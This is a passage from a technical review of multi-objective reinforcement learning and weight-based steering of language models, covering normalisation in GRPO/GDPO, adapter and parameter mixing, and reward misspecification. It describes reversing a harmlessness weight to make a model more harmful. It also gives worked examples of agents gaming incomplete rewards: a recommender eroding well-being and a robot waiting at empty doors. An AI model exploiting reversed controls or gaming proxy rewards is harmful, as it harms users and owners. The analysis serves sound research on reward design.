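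The near-zero result for towers has at least two possible explanations. The agent may not respond to that weight, or it may already destroy about as many towers as it can at most settings. The paper notes that some features level off once their weight passes a certain point. A single overall score would hide these differences between features. An operator who knew only that the Snake agent avoided death reliably would not know whether the other two controls were as reliable.

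### Could a perfect agent have a negative correlation?

The Snake agent tended to eat fewer dead snakes when the weight on them went up. An earlier section showed that even an optimal agent can do this between two particular weight settings when there are three features and the weights sum to one. A negative correlation over the whole range of weights is much harder to explain.

If an optimal agent faces every possible weighting of food, dead snakes and death, spread evenly, the correlation between the weight on dead snakes and the agent's total for dead snakes must be zero or higher. Among weightings with the same ratio of food to death, raising the weight on dead snakes shrinks the other two weights in proportion, so by the monotonicity proof, the agent's total for dead snakes cannot fall. Because the weightings are evenly spread, each group with the same ratio also has the same distribution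 of weights on dead snakes, so differences between groups can't create a negative correlation either.

The test used only 30 weightings, which are only approximately evenly spread. In a contrived problem, that unevenness could give even an optimal agent a correlation somewhat below zero, so the −0.16 for food may mean little, but a correlation of −0.66 would be hard to produce this way.

The training or the reward design is therefore probably at fault, as de las Heras Molins and colleagues also suspect. One plausible cause is that the reward for eating a dead snake is a hundredth the size of the penalty for dying, so runs that put nearly all the weight on dead snakes give the network a very weak signal to learn from.

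Competition is another possible explanation. The proof covers one agent in a fixed environment, but all 256 snakes in a test received the same weights. Raising the weight on dead snakes changed every rival's behaviour, so even a snake that responded perfectly might have found less to eat. Varying one snake's weights while keeping its rivals' fixed would help separate these explanations.

### Better coverage with worse obedience

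In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar conflict between scores in a simulated city, where an agent assigns resources such as water and labour to competing demands. They raised the weight on one objective from 0 to 1 in steps, filled in the other weights at random, and computed the rank correlation between that weight and the objective's result. They then rescaled the correlation to run from 0 to 1 and averaged it over the objectives, so a score of 0.5 means no relationship.

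The clearest cases are three large problems with 100 resources and 100 demands. The researchers compared a standard network with two networks designed to process the links between resources and demands. On one of these problems, the better of the two specialised networks found far better allocations overall, with more than four times the hypervolume of the standard network. But its results hardly followed the weights. Its ordering score was 0.54, against 0.82 for the standard network, which corresponds to average rank correlations of 0.08 and 0.64.

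The same thing happened on a smaller problem when Jiang and colleagues compared training methods. The method with the highest hypervolume, 0.92 of the ideal, had an ordering score of 0.65, while another with a hypervolume of 0.90 had an ordering score of 0.92. A designer who chose by hypervolume would have got slightly more coverage but much less control.

More features do not necessarily make an agent harder to control. On a deliberately simple problem with 20 objectives, the ordering score still reached 0.89. All these results come from only five training runs per method, and the runs differed widely on the hardest problems. The researchers' own agent combines the objectives with a non-linear formula rather than a weighted sum, so the monotonicity proof does not apply to it.

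### How reusing experience can narrow the range of weights

Hindsight experience replay, a popular method for training with less data, can damage an agent's response to its weights when it is extended to preferences. If a robot sets out for one place and ends up at another, the method stores the run as a successful example of reaching the second place. Some researchers have applied the same idea to preferences. If an agent receives equal weights but collects mostly energy, they change the stored weights to favour energy, as if the agent had been asked for that trade-off.

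The analogy is weak because a robot that reaches a place has succeeded in reaching it, however it got there, while a robot that breaks down outside the depot after saving a little energy and delivering nothing has not shown how to act when only energy matters. If many runs end like this, nearly all the stored weights become (0, 1), and the network gets hardly any training on other weights.

Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested this relabelling on 36 combinations of four algorithms and nine simulated control tasks. Relabelling reduced performance in 19 combinations, improved it in one and had no clear effect in the other 16. In the worst case, average performance fell by four times the typical variation between training runs. Their main score was expected utility, based on the returns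 the agent actually got at each weighting.

They first corrected a flaw in the usual relabelling formula, which replaces negative totals with zero. A feature that records a penalty, such as one for energy use, is always negative, so the formula never gave it any weight. On one task, this flaw accounted for all of the apparent harm. The count of 19 comes from the corrected version.

To see what went wrong, the researchers measured the share of possible weightings at which an agent scored less than 90% of what it would have scored without relabelling. This share averaged 69% in the harmed combinations. In three of the four badly harmed cases they examined closely, agents still did well near the trade-offs they had happened to achieve during training and much worse elsewhere.

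Bonin and colleagues also ruled out several other explanations:

- Noisy labels were not the main cause. Labels based on the rest of the run, which are much less noisy, recovered only 7% of the loss in one test. The value networks also had smaller prediction errors on relabelled data in 34 of the 36 combinations.
- Falling over made things worse for a one-legged hopping robot, because short runs produce extreme labels. But two tasks that never end early were among the most harmed.
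- Changing how the agent stored or discarded old experience did no harm in any of the tests.

On the hopping task, relabelling a quarter or half of the stored steps had almost no effect, relabelling three-quarters did moderate harm, and relabelling all of them did severe harm. Leaving the original weights on a minority of the steps was enough to keep the network trained across the whole range of weights.

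This suggested a simple repair, which is to store a mixture of the two sets of weights:

w_used = 0.75 × w_requested + 0.25 × w_achieved

With these proportions fixed for every task, the mixture restored performance in 16 of the 19 harmed combinations and cut the share of badly served weightings from 69% to 6%. In the one case where relabelling had helped, the mixture helped more. It made one previously unaffected combination worse. All the tasks had only two or three features.

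This is not evidence against reusing experience with randomly drawn weights, as envelope Q-learning does. Bonin and colleagues tried random relabelling on two tasks and found no clear harm. Random relabelling keeps the full range of weights in the training data, whereas relabelling with achieved weights can narrow that range to what the agent has already done.

### Training a network to respond to its weights

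An agent can also fail to respond to its weights even when its training data covers all of them. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this partly to the order of operations in the PPO recipe, where adding up the weighted advantages lets gains on one feature cancel losses on another. In their experiments, this cancellation removed up to 65% of the total size of the advantages, and the updates for different features conflicted in 36% to 53% of training steps.

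Some of that cancellation is correct. If an action gains 0.3 parcels and loses 0.3 units of energy, it is no better or worse than average at equal weights, so training should not change how often the agent takes it.

The proposed method, D3PO, applies PPO's limit on policy changes to each feature separately and applies the weights afterwards. It differs from the usual recipe only when the limit takes effect. Suppose the limit is 20% and the current update has already raised the probability of the example action by 25%. Under the usual recipe, the weighted advantage is zero, so the probability stays there. D3PO stops the parcel gain from raising the probability further, but still lets the energy loss lower it.

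D3PO's other addition is a direct incentive to respond to the weights. During training, the method makes a small random change to the weights, from w to w′, and compares the policy's action probabilities before and after. It adds a penalty of

(D(w, w′) − α‖w − w′‖₁)²

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and ‖w − w′‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes in the weights. The penalty is zero when behaviour changes by exactly α for each unit of change in the weights. If α is zero, the formula penalises every difference and encourages the network to ignore its weights.

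Ambadkar and colleagues removed each addition in turn. On a simulated humanoid with two features, the full method had an expected utility of 511, which fell to 383 without the penalty and 287 without the separate limits. In both cases, the agent's results showed only a single trade-off. On two simpler bodies, removing the additions lowered expected utility by only 2% to 14%.

The penalty can conflict with optimal behaviour. The delivery robot should take route C at every weight on parcels between 0.2 and 0.8, but a robot trained with this penalty would have an incentive to vary its choices within that range. A designer who wants an agent to respond visibly to every adjustment may accept some loss of value. The penalty also doesn't depend on the direction of the change. The contrary robot changes its behaviour exactly as much as the obedient one, so only the reward can teach the network which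 way to change, and designers still need to test each feature to find out whether the network has learned this.

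## Steering language models with weights over several reward scores

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, and usually care about several qualities of a response. The model's state is the prompt plus the text it has produced so far, and each action adds a token. Scores usually arrive only when the response is complete. Some come from reward models, networks trained to predict people's judgements, and others from fixed rules, such as checking whether the response stays under 4,000 tokens. A policy's feature totals are then its average scores for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity. Shifting weight from brevity to helpfulness can give a long answer a higher total reward than a short one.

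A developer can use the reward weights to compute the training reward, give them to the model as an input, or use them to mix separately trained models. Only the last two options let a user change the weights without more training.

### Weights in the training reward

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that a model trained on one weighting can do worse for a user with different weights than a system that picks among varied candidates using that user's weights. Training normally includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If this penalty is weak, the trained model produces almost only the responses that score best under its training weights, so it does worse when the user's weights favour different responses.

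The trade-off the model learns may also differ from the one the weights imply. The popular algorithm group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of responses to the same prompt and adds up each response's weighted scores. It then subtracts the group's average total from each total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. Training makes responses with above-average totals more likely and those with below-average totals less likely.

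*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this order of operations discards information. Suppose a model gives two answers to a maths question, one correct but too long and the other short but wrong. With weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on length, their rewards are 0.9 and 0.1, which GRPO normalises to 0.71 and −0.71. Weights of 0.51 and 0.49 give the same normalised values, so the weights determine which answer GRPO favours but not by how much.

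GDPO normalises each score separately, then applies the weights and rescales the sums across the whole batch. Before the rescaling, the correct answer gets 0.57 under the first weights and 0.01 under the second. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves more generally that summing first maps many combinations of scores to the same training signal, while separate normalisation generally does not. Summing first also lets the scores that vary most dominate. Earlier work described this problem for image generators, and *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) calls it a known failure of GRPO.

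Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools, with one score for correctness and one for format. Over five runs, GDPO raised average accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8%, and the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.3% to 80.7%. When they instead used GRPO without its division by the standard deviation, the model never produced the right format.

Separate normalisation also makes the trade-off between scores vary from prompt to prompt, even though the weights are fixed. If one answer in a group of 16 is correct, the standard deviation of the correctness score is 0.25, so after normalisation the correct answer is 4 units above the others. If eight are correct, the standard deviation is 0.52 and the gap is only 1.9 units. Compared with a length score whose spread is the same in both groups, correctness counts about twice as much on the harder question.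 *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that the method is still an implicit form of weighting, and that updates for conflicting scores can still interfere with each other.

Correlation between scores distorts the weights even after normalisation. If a small update changes each response's probability in proportion to its advantage, the average of each score moves in proportion to its covariance with the advantage. For two normalised scores with correlation ρ, the pushes are

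score 1: w₁ + ρw₂

score 2: w₂ + ρw₁

Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and a correlation of −0.8 within a group. The push on helpfulness is 0.6 − 0.32 = 0.28, and the push on harmlessness is 0.4 − 0.48 = −0.08. The update lowers harmlessness even though it has 40% of the weight. At this correlation, both scores rise only if each weight is above about 0.44. Positive correlation causes double counting. If a developer gives equal weights to helpfulness, a "quality" score that has a correlation of 0.9 with it, and an unrelated brevity score, the push on helpfulness is 1.9 times the push on brevity.

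### When one score is easier to raise

Liu and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering, on maths problems. Each response earned one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Staying within the limit was much easier to learn than answering correctly. On a smaller model, the length score reached its maximum within about 100 training steps while correctness fell.

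The researchers then kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. Lowering it to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long responses on AIME, a set of competition problems, by no more than 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. They had more success with a modified length feature that gave its point only if the answer was also correct. The table gives the AIME results with both weights at 1.

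| Training | Correct answers | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length score | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, ordinary length score | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length score requires a correct answer | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length score requires a correct answer | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the changed feature, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of over-long responses, as a user would expect. Making the weight usable therefore required changing the feature rather than choosing a better value for the weight.

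*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training language models, describes a similar failure in a search agent. Training on a weighted sum improved the agent's use of evidence and reduced its costs and redundancy, but the share of exactly right answers dropped even though the training score looked healthy throughout. Correctness is sometimes the faster score, however. In a tool-use task with equal weights, *SAW* (2026) found that correctness levelled off quickly while format was still changing.

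### Weights as an input to the model

Two methods from 2024 made the weights adjustable after training. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (2024) introduced Directional Preference Alignment, which takes a preference vector of length one. The vector (0.8, −0.6), whose second number is the weight on verbosity, produces shorter answers. Conditional Language Policy trains one model under many weightings. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), it feeds the weights into the model's attention layers, which control how the model combines information from different parts of the text, instead of only describing them in the prompt.

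A recent method, LambdaMix, also changes the model's parameters directly. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, freeze the original model and give it one adapter per score. An adapter is a small set of trainable adjustments to the model's parameters. For a weight vector w, each adapted layer uses

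original parameters + c × (w₁ × adapter 1 + w₂ × adapter 2)

where c is a constant. During training, the method draws a weight vector, mixes the adapters accordingly and generates a group of responses. It normalises each score, combines the scores using the same weights, and updates both adapters. A user who later enters new weights gets a new mixture of the same two adapters.

The researchers tested whether both uses of the weights were necessary. They trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on helpfulness and harmlessness, and tested each version at eleven weightings. Each range in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest average score.

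| Method | Hypervolume | Range of helpfulness | Range of harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Only the adapter mixture varies in training | 0.814 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Only the reward weights vary in training | 0.796 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Neither varies in training | 0.820 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Weights written in the prompt | 0.776 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

Varying only the mixture or only the reward weights gave a user almost no control, even though the hypervolume stayed fairly high. This fits the results from games and control tasks in the previous section, where good coverage did not guarantee that the agent would respond to the weights. Varying only the mixture trains every mixture towards the same balance of rewards, while varying only the reward weights trains a single mixture towards conflicting balances.

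Changing the weights also had a consistent effect on maths problems with extra instructions about format, length or wording. As the weight on correctness rose from 0 to 1, a larger model went from 47% to 95% correct, while its compliance with the instructions fell from 98% to 75%. Neither score reversed direction between neighbouring settings.

These are averages over many prompts, and the scores for a single prompt can follow a different pattern. When asked about manipulation in marketing, the smaller model declined with all the weight on harmlessness, and its harmlessness score was 10.6. That score fell to 5.8 at equal weights but rose to 7.8 with all the weight on helpfulness.

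Karouzos and Aletras also ran LambdaMix without normalising each score separately. Separate normalisation improved hypervolume on all four models tested for helpfulness and harmlessness, but on only two of four for maths. It lowered hypervolume on both models tested in a third task, which was to rewrite comments to hide personal details while keeping the wording. Normalisation therefore does not always help, particularly when the scores already share a range. Each experiment used only two scores.

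### Averaging the parameters of separate models

A developer can also train one model for each score and mix the finished models. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) starts every training run from the same pretrained model, then averages the resulting parameters using the user's weights for the scores. This requires one training run per score, but the averaged model runs no slower than a single one.

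Although combined parameters need not serve either goal, as an earlier section noted, Rame and colleagues derive a case in which averaging works. Let θ stand for all the parameters of a model, and let θᵢ be the parameters that maximise score i. If the models stay close to their shared starting point, a quadratic function may describe each score well over the small region between them:

Rᵢ(θ) = Rᵢ(θᵢ) − ηᵢ‖θ − θᵢ‖²

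The curvature ηᵢ measures how fast the score falls as the parameters move away from their best values. To maximise the weighted sum of the scores, set its gradient to zero:

Σ wᵢηᵢ(θ − θᵢ) = 0

θ = (Σ wᵢηᵢθᵢ) / (Σ wᵢηᵢ)

If all the scores have the same curvature, ηᵢ cancels, and the best parameters are Σ wᵢθᵢ when the weights sum to one. Averaging the models with these weights therefore gives the same parameters as training on the weighted reward.

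If the curvatures differ, the user's weights are the wrong mixing proportions. With two scores, equal weights and curvatures of 1 and 4, the best mixture uses 20% of the first model and 80% of the second. The curvature can also differ from one parameter to another, and then no single proportion is right for the whole model. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example with two parameters, x and y:

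R₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

R₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The best parameters are (1, 1) for the first score and (3, −1) for the second. Averaging them gives (2, 0), where the two scores average −3.5. The best point for equal weights is (2, −0.6), where the scores average −2.6. The best mix of the two models, about 29% of the first and 71% of the second, reaches only −2.86.

Rame and colleagues bound this loss when the curvature varies by parameter. Let M be the largest ratio between the two scores' curvatures for any parameter. At equal weights, if each specialised model beats the other by the same margin on its own score, the best mixture loses at most 3% of that margin when M is 2 and at most 17% when M is 10.

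The quadratic approximation fails if the models are far apart. Even two networks that behave identically can have a useless average. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that an attention layer multiplies two sets of parameters together, so reversing the sign of both changes nothing, but averaging the original sets with the reversed ones gives zero. Starting from a shared pretrained model makes this kind of mismatch less likely, but Shi and colleagues prove that parameter averaging has no general guarantee under the usual training penalty.

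In practice, averaging often works well. Rame and colleagues tested it on two summarisation tasks with a 7-billion-parameter language model, measuring the area between the achieved trade-offs and an ideal point (lower is better). Averaging scored 0.367 on one task and 1.176 on the other, while models trained on the weighted rewards scored 0.340 and 1.186. Doubling the length of training did not visibly harm the results. Averaging did worse when the rewards strongly opposed each other, as the derivation suggests it would. Training on such rewards moves the models further apart, and the rewards probably also differ more in curvature.

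Xie and colleagues reduce the problem by training each model on a mixture of the scores. In their two-parameter example, they train one model with weights of (0.6, 0.4) and the other with (0.4, 0.6). Averaging the two models gives about (2, −0.58), very close to the best point. For helpfulness and harmlessness in a language model, their method achieved a hypervolume of 1.24, compared with 1.06 for ordinary averaging.

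### Mixing the output probabilities

Shi and colleagues combine the models' predictions instead of their parameters. Suppose that training on each score includes a Kullback–Leibler penalty of strength β for departing from the starting model π₀. The best policy for score i gives a response y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(Rᵢ(y)/β)

Raise each policy's probabilities to the power of its weight and multiply them. Because the weights sum to one, the product is proportional to

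π₀(y) × e^((w₁R₁(y) + w₂R₂(y) + …)/β)

This is the best policy for the weighted reward under the same penalty. Unlike parameter averaging, the method needs no assumption about curvature. The models can differ in size as long as they divide text into the same tokens.

The result is exact for whole responses, but the models generate one token at a time. Multiplying their next-token probabilities is only an approximation, because two models may favour the same token but continue from it differently, like the delivery robot's two base policies at the junction.

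Shi and colleagues report that, with equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, mixing the models' probabilities gave an overall reward 12.8% higher than averaging their parameters. Training directly on the weighted reward still did better at balancing harmlessness and humour. Mixing probabilities also requires running every model for each token. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) notes that this doubles the time and memory needed for two models, and suggests mixing parameters instead to reduce both.

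The weights can also be negative, so a harmlessness control is easy to reverse. In a safety test, changing the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness from (1, 0) to (5, −4) lowered a model's harmlessness score from −8.3 to −14.9. This happened without anyone training a model to be harmful, because the model trained for harmlessness already contained the necessary information. Karouzos and Aletras recommend that developers test the available settings for harmful outputs and restrict them where necessary.

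### Changes that nobody requested

Most users steer a language model with words rather than weights. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured how precisely this works. They asked models to rewrite texts with requests such as "slightly more formal" or "much longer", and used fixed formulas to score reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length from 0 to 1. The main test paired each of 64 texts with 32 goals. Each goal called for changes to three of the four attributes and no change to the fourth.

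They separate two kinds of error, miscalibration and side effects. Suppose a text scores 0.3 for difficulty and 0.4 for formality, and a user wants to raise difficulty to 0.7 without changing formality. The model returns a text that scores 0.6 for difficulty and 0.7 for formality. Difficulty fell short of its target by 0.1, which is a quarter of the requested change of 0.4, so the miscalibration is 0.25. Formality also rose by 0.3. Side effects are measured as the proportion of the total distance moved that is at right angles to the request, which here is 0.3 out of 0.42, or about 71%.

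Larger models were better calibrated but still had large side effects. Between versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, median miscalibration fell from 0.67 to 0.46. But even Llama 3.3 70B, which had the smallest side effects in its family, had a median of 0.72. It did worse when a request went against the usual pattern in written text. Its steering error, the distance between the requested and actual scores, was 0.40 when the request moved difficulty and formality together and 0.54 when it moved them in opposite directions. (All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.)

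Rewording the prompt barely reduced side effects. Sampling four responses from the 8-billion-parameter model and keeping the best lowered its steering error to 0.40, slightly below that of a single response from GPT-4.1. The model could therefore produce suitable rewrites but rarely did.

Chang and colleagues then trained this model by reinforcement learning on requests to change either difficulty or formality, with higher rewards for lower steering error. The table shows the average results for this model and for two versions trained on only part of the error.

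| Reward | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Full steering error | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Requested change only | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Side effects only | 0.39 | 1.46 | 0.03 |

Side effects more than doubled when the reward ignored the attribute that was supposed to stay fixed. A developer who wants a score to stay the same therefore needs to include that score in the reward. The original model's low figure for side effects is partly misleading, because it copied the text unchanged in 13% of cases.

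The researchers also report that training nearly closed the gap in side effects between requests that followed the usual pattern and requests that went against it. The gap narrowed mainly because side effects on the usual requests rose from 0.22 to 0.32, while those on the unusual requests fell only from 0.33 to 0.32.

### Fitting the weights to one person

Users may not know which weights match their preferences, or even which features matter to them. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) infer both from comparisons between pairs of responses. Ordinary reward models average over everyone. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, a system that always gives the majority's choice disappoints nearly half of them.

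In their method, a network computes a list of features φ for each response, and each person has a weight vector w. The probability that the person prefers response y to response y′ is

σ(w·(φ(y) − φ(y′)))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose y scores 1 higher than y′ on one feature and 2 lower on another. A person with weights of (2, 0.5) has a weighted difference of 1 and would choose y 73% of the time. For a person with weights of (1, 1) the difference is −1, and the figure is 27%.

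The network learns the features and the raters' weights together, from comparisons that record which rater made them. For a new person, it keeps the features fixed and fits only that person's weights, w, by standard logistic regression, which needs few examples. According to the theory, recruiting many raters is better than asking each for many comparisons, because with a fixed number of raters the error bound stays above zero however many comparisons each one makes.

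The test used simulated people who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. The network received their choices but not the properties. After ten comparisons from each of 500 new people, a version with 32 learned features predicted about 70% of their other choices. Fitting personal weights to features from an ordinary reward model was no better than using one reward model for everyone, so the features have to reflect how people differ. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten comparisons in a prompt, did no better than chance, though both models are now old.

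The simulation suited the method because every simulated person's taste was a weighted sum. A more realistic test used published reward models in place of users, and each model provided 50 comparisons. The method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases, but the researchers had kept only the examples on which at least three of these models disagreed with the majority.

A fitted preference vector can steer any method that accepts weights, including GPI. Barreto and colleagues tried something simpler, using the reward model to pick the best of up to 40 ready-made responses. The personal reward model did better than the shared one, by a margin that grew with the number of responses.

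A preference vector over learned features is harder to adjust by hand than one over named features. Doubling a learned feature and halving its weight leaves every prediction unchanged, and so does replacing two features with suitable blends of them and adjusting the weights to match. A large weight on a learned feature therefore may not correspond to anything a person would recognise, although developers can add named features, such as safety, alongside the learned ones.

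## When the features leave out part of what was intended

The span of the features is the set of reward functions that a weighted sum of those features can reproduce exactly. What a designer wants can fall outside this span if no feature measures something that matters, or if two features are valuable only in combination. An agent can then maximise its weighted sum perfectly and still do poorly at what the designer wanted.

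### A cost that no feature records

Suppose route C now runs through a kitchen, where the delivery robot causes 0.9 spills (an expected discounted total, like the others), and each spill is worth −1 to the owner. The owner values parcels and energy equally and sets equal weights.

| Route | Parcels delivered | Energy saved | Spills | Weighted sum | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
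| B | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 |

The robot takes route C, the worst of the three for its owner. An owner who noticed the spills could make the robot take route A by raising the weight on parcels to 0.85, but this works only while no route beyond these three has spills. If a fourth route opened with totals of 1.0 for parcels, 0.1 for energy and 2 for spills, the robot would value it at 0.865 and A at 0.85, so it would take the new route.

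A more reliable fix is to add spills as a third feature with a weight of −1. The robot then values C at −0.1, as its owner does. This requires a spill sensor, and more training because the stored successor features contain no predictions about spills.

### Why better optimisation can make an omission worse

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when a small omission can do serious harm even if the agent does well on everything else. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that depends on only J of them. More of any attribute is better, but they all draw on the same limited resources.

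In the paper's example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The overall value is the sum of these four attributes. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the attributes can total at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and the system shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement.

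| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout, but the overall value rises only at first and ends below where it started. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, the overall value eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes they put in the objective.

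Diversity and well-being end at their minimum because, as long as either is above it, the system can raise its score by reducing that feature slightly and using the freed resources to increase revenue.

The minimum here is zero, which limits the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for any given level, the overall value ends up below it if the minimum of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. This is true of every continuous objective that increases with each of its J attributes, so changing their weights does not help. The theorem requires that, for any level of value, the states that are both achievable and at least that good form a bounded set, so a state too far out in any direction is either unachievable or below that level.

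Diminishing returns can produce this pattern. But if people valued every attribute at a constant rate, and resources could move between attributes at the same rates, taking from one to increase another would leave total value unchanged and the theorem would not apply. It also does not apply to a robot with three fixed routes, which can do no worse than −0.1. The danger is greatest for agents that keep finding new options.

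One remedy is for the robot to keep every unmentioned attribute at its current level while it improves the others. Any gain on the objective then benefits the person, provided the objective values the mentioned attributes as the person does. This is difficult because the robot must avoid disturbing many things that nobody specified.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) offers an automatic substitute for that list. The agent gets an extra reward for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. A spill that blocks a corridor would reduce this reward. But the reward can also give the agent a reason to interfere with others, for example to stop them from doing something irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues therefore count only the tasks that would be achievable by default, such as if the agent did nothing, and show that in deterministic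 environments this removes the incentive to interfere. A harm that leaves every later task achievable, as noise at night might, would probably still not reduce the reward.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is for the person to revise the objective at regular intervals. They have to assume that the robot gives up unmentioned attributes only when this improves the mentioned ones. Otherwise the robot could ruin an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain before the person reacted, and the safest policy would be to switch the robot off immediately.

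Under this assumption, the objective should contain the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the value an attribute adds per unit of resources. In the example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, revenue and engagement are seven times as sensitive as the other two, so they are the right pair to improve. Once all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the person should stop the system.

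A preference vector lets designers make such revisions without retraining the agent, but only for attributes that are already features. For example, they can raise the weight on diversity if it is a feature with a weight of zero. If nobody measures diversity, they first have to notice that it is falling.

### Treating the designer's weights as evidence

An agent can also be cautious about weights that its designer had no reason to think about. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the designer's weights as evidence about what the designer wants, and not as a definition of it. They assume that designers tend to choose weights that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

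P(chosen weights | true weights w) ∝ e^(β w·v)

Here v is the vector of feature totals that an agent collects in the training environment if it follows the chosen weights, and β is higher for a more skilful designer. The agent starts with a prior over the true weights and updates it by Bayes' rule.

Suppose the delivery robot can detect spills, but its designer tested it in a depot where nothing could spill and left the weight on spills at zero. Every policy in that depot has a spill total of zero, so the designer's choice is equally likely whatever the true weight on spills, and the robot can't learn anything about the true weight from that choice.

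If the robot considers weights of −1, 0 and 1 equally likely, the average weight is 0, so it still takes route C if it maximises expected value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more cautious rule, which scores each option by its worst case over a sample of plausible weights. The worst case for C is −0.1, while A and B are worth 0.5 whatever the weight on spills, so the robot avoids C.

Adding a constant to a feature for every option doesn't affect ordinary planning, but it can change which option has the best worst case. A worst-case planner therefore needs a reference point. In the paper's tests, comparing each option with the average features from training worked best.

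The main experiments used a grid where a robot had to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map had no lava, but lava covered 5% of the test maps. A robot that followed its reward weights literally would drive through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design went around it.

In a harder version, no feature identified lava. The robot received 50 sensor readings for each square, and the designer fitted a linear reward to readings from grass, dirt and the target. Lava produced unfamiliar readings. Many rewards that matched the designer's on familiar terrain gave these readings different values, so the cautious robot still avoided lava. It did worse when the designer first passed the readings through a classifier that recognised only the three familiar terrains, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

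Inverse reward design can therefore handle a harm that has no feature of its own, as long as the harm affects something the agent measures. If the delivery robot measures only parcels and energy, a spill does not change its data, and the robot cannot detect the spill by reasoning about the weights.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the true reward is close to linear in the features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires only the designer's reward to be linear, and the true reward can come from any family for which the agent can do the Bayesian updating. A cautious agent that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the agent will need to ask its designer follow-up questions.

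### A reward for two things at once

Even when the features include everything relevant, a linear reward may be unable to express what was intended. Suppose one feature is 1 when the robot is at a customer's door with a parcel, and another is 1 when the customer is at the door. The owner's intended reward is 1 when both features are 1 in the same step and 0 otherwise.

A designer might use least squares to find the linear reward with the smallest average squared error. If the four cases are equally likely and there is no constant term, this means minimising w₁² + w₂² + (1 − w₁ − w₂)², which gives weights of 1/3 each.

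| Robot at the door | Customer at the door | Intended reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 1/3 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 1/3 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 2/3 |

Ignoring discounting, the agent scores 3.3 for waiting ten steps at a door with nobody there and 0.67 for one successful delivery, so it prefers to wait outside empty houses.

Adding a constant term to the fit changes the weights to 1/2 each and subtracts 1/4 from every step. Waiting at an empty house for ten steps then scores 2.5, while one delivery and nine steps with neither feature present score −1.5.

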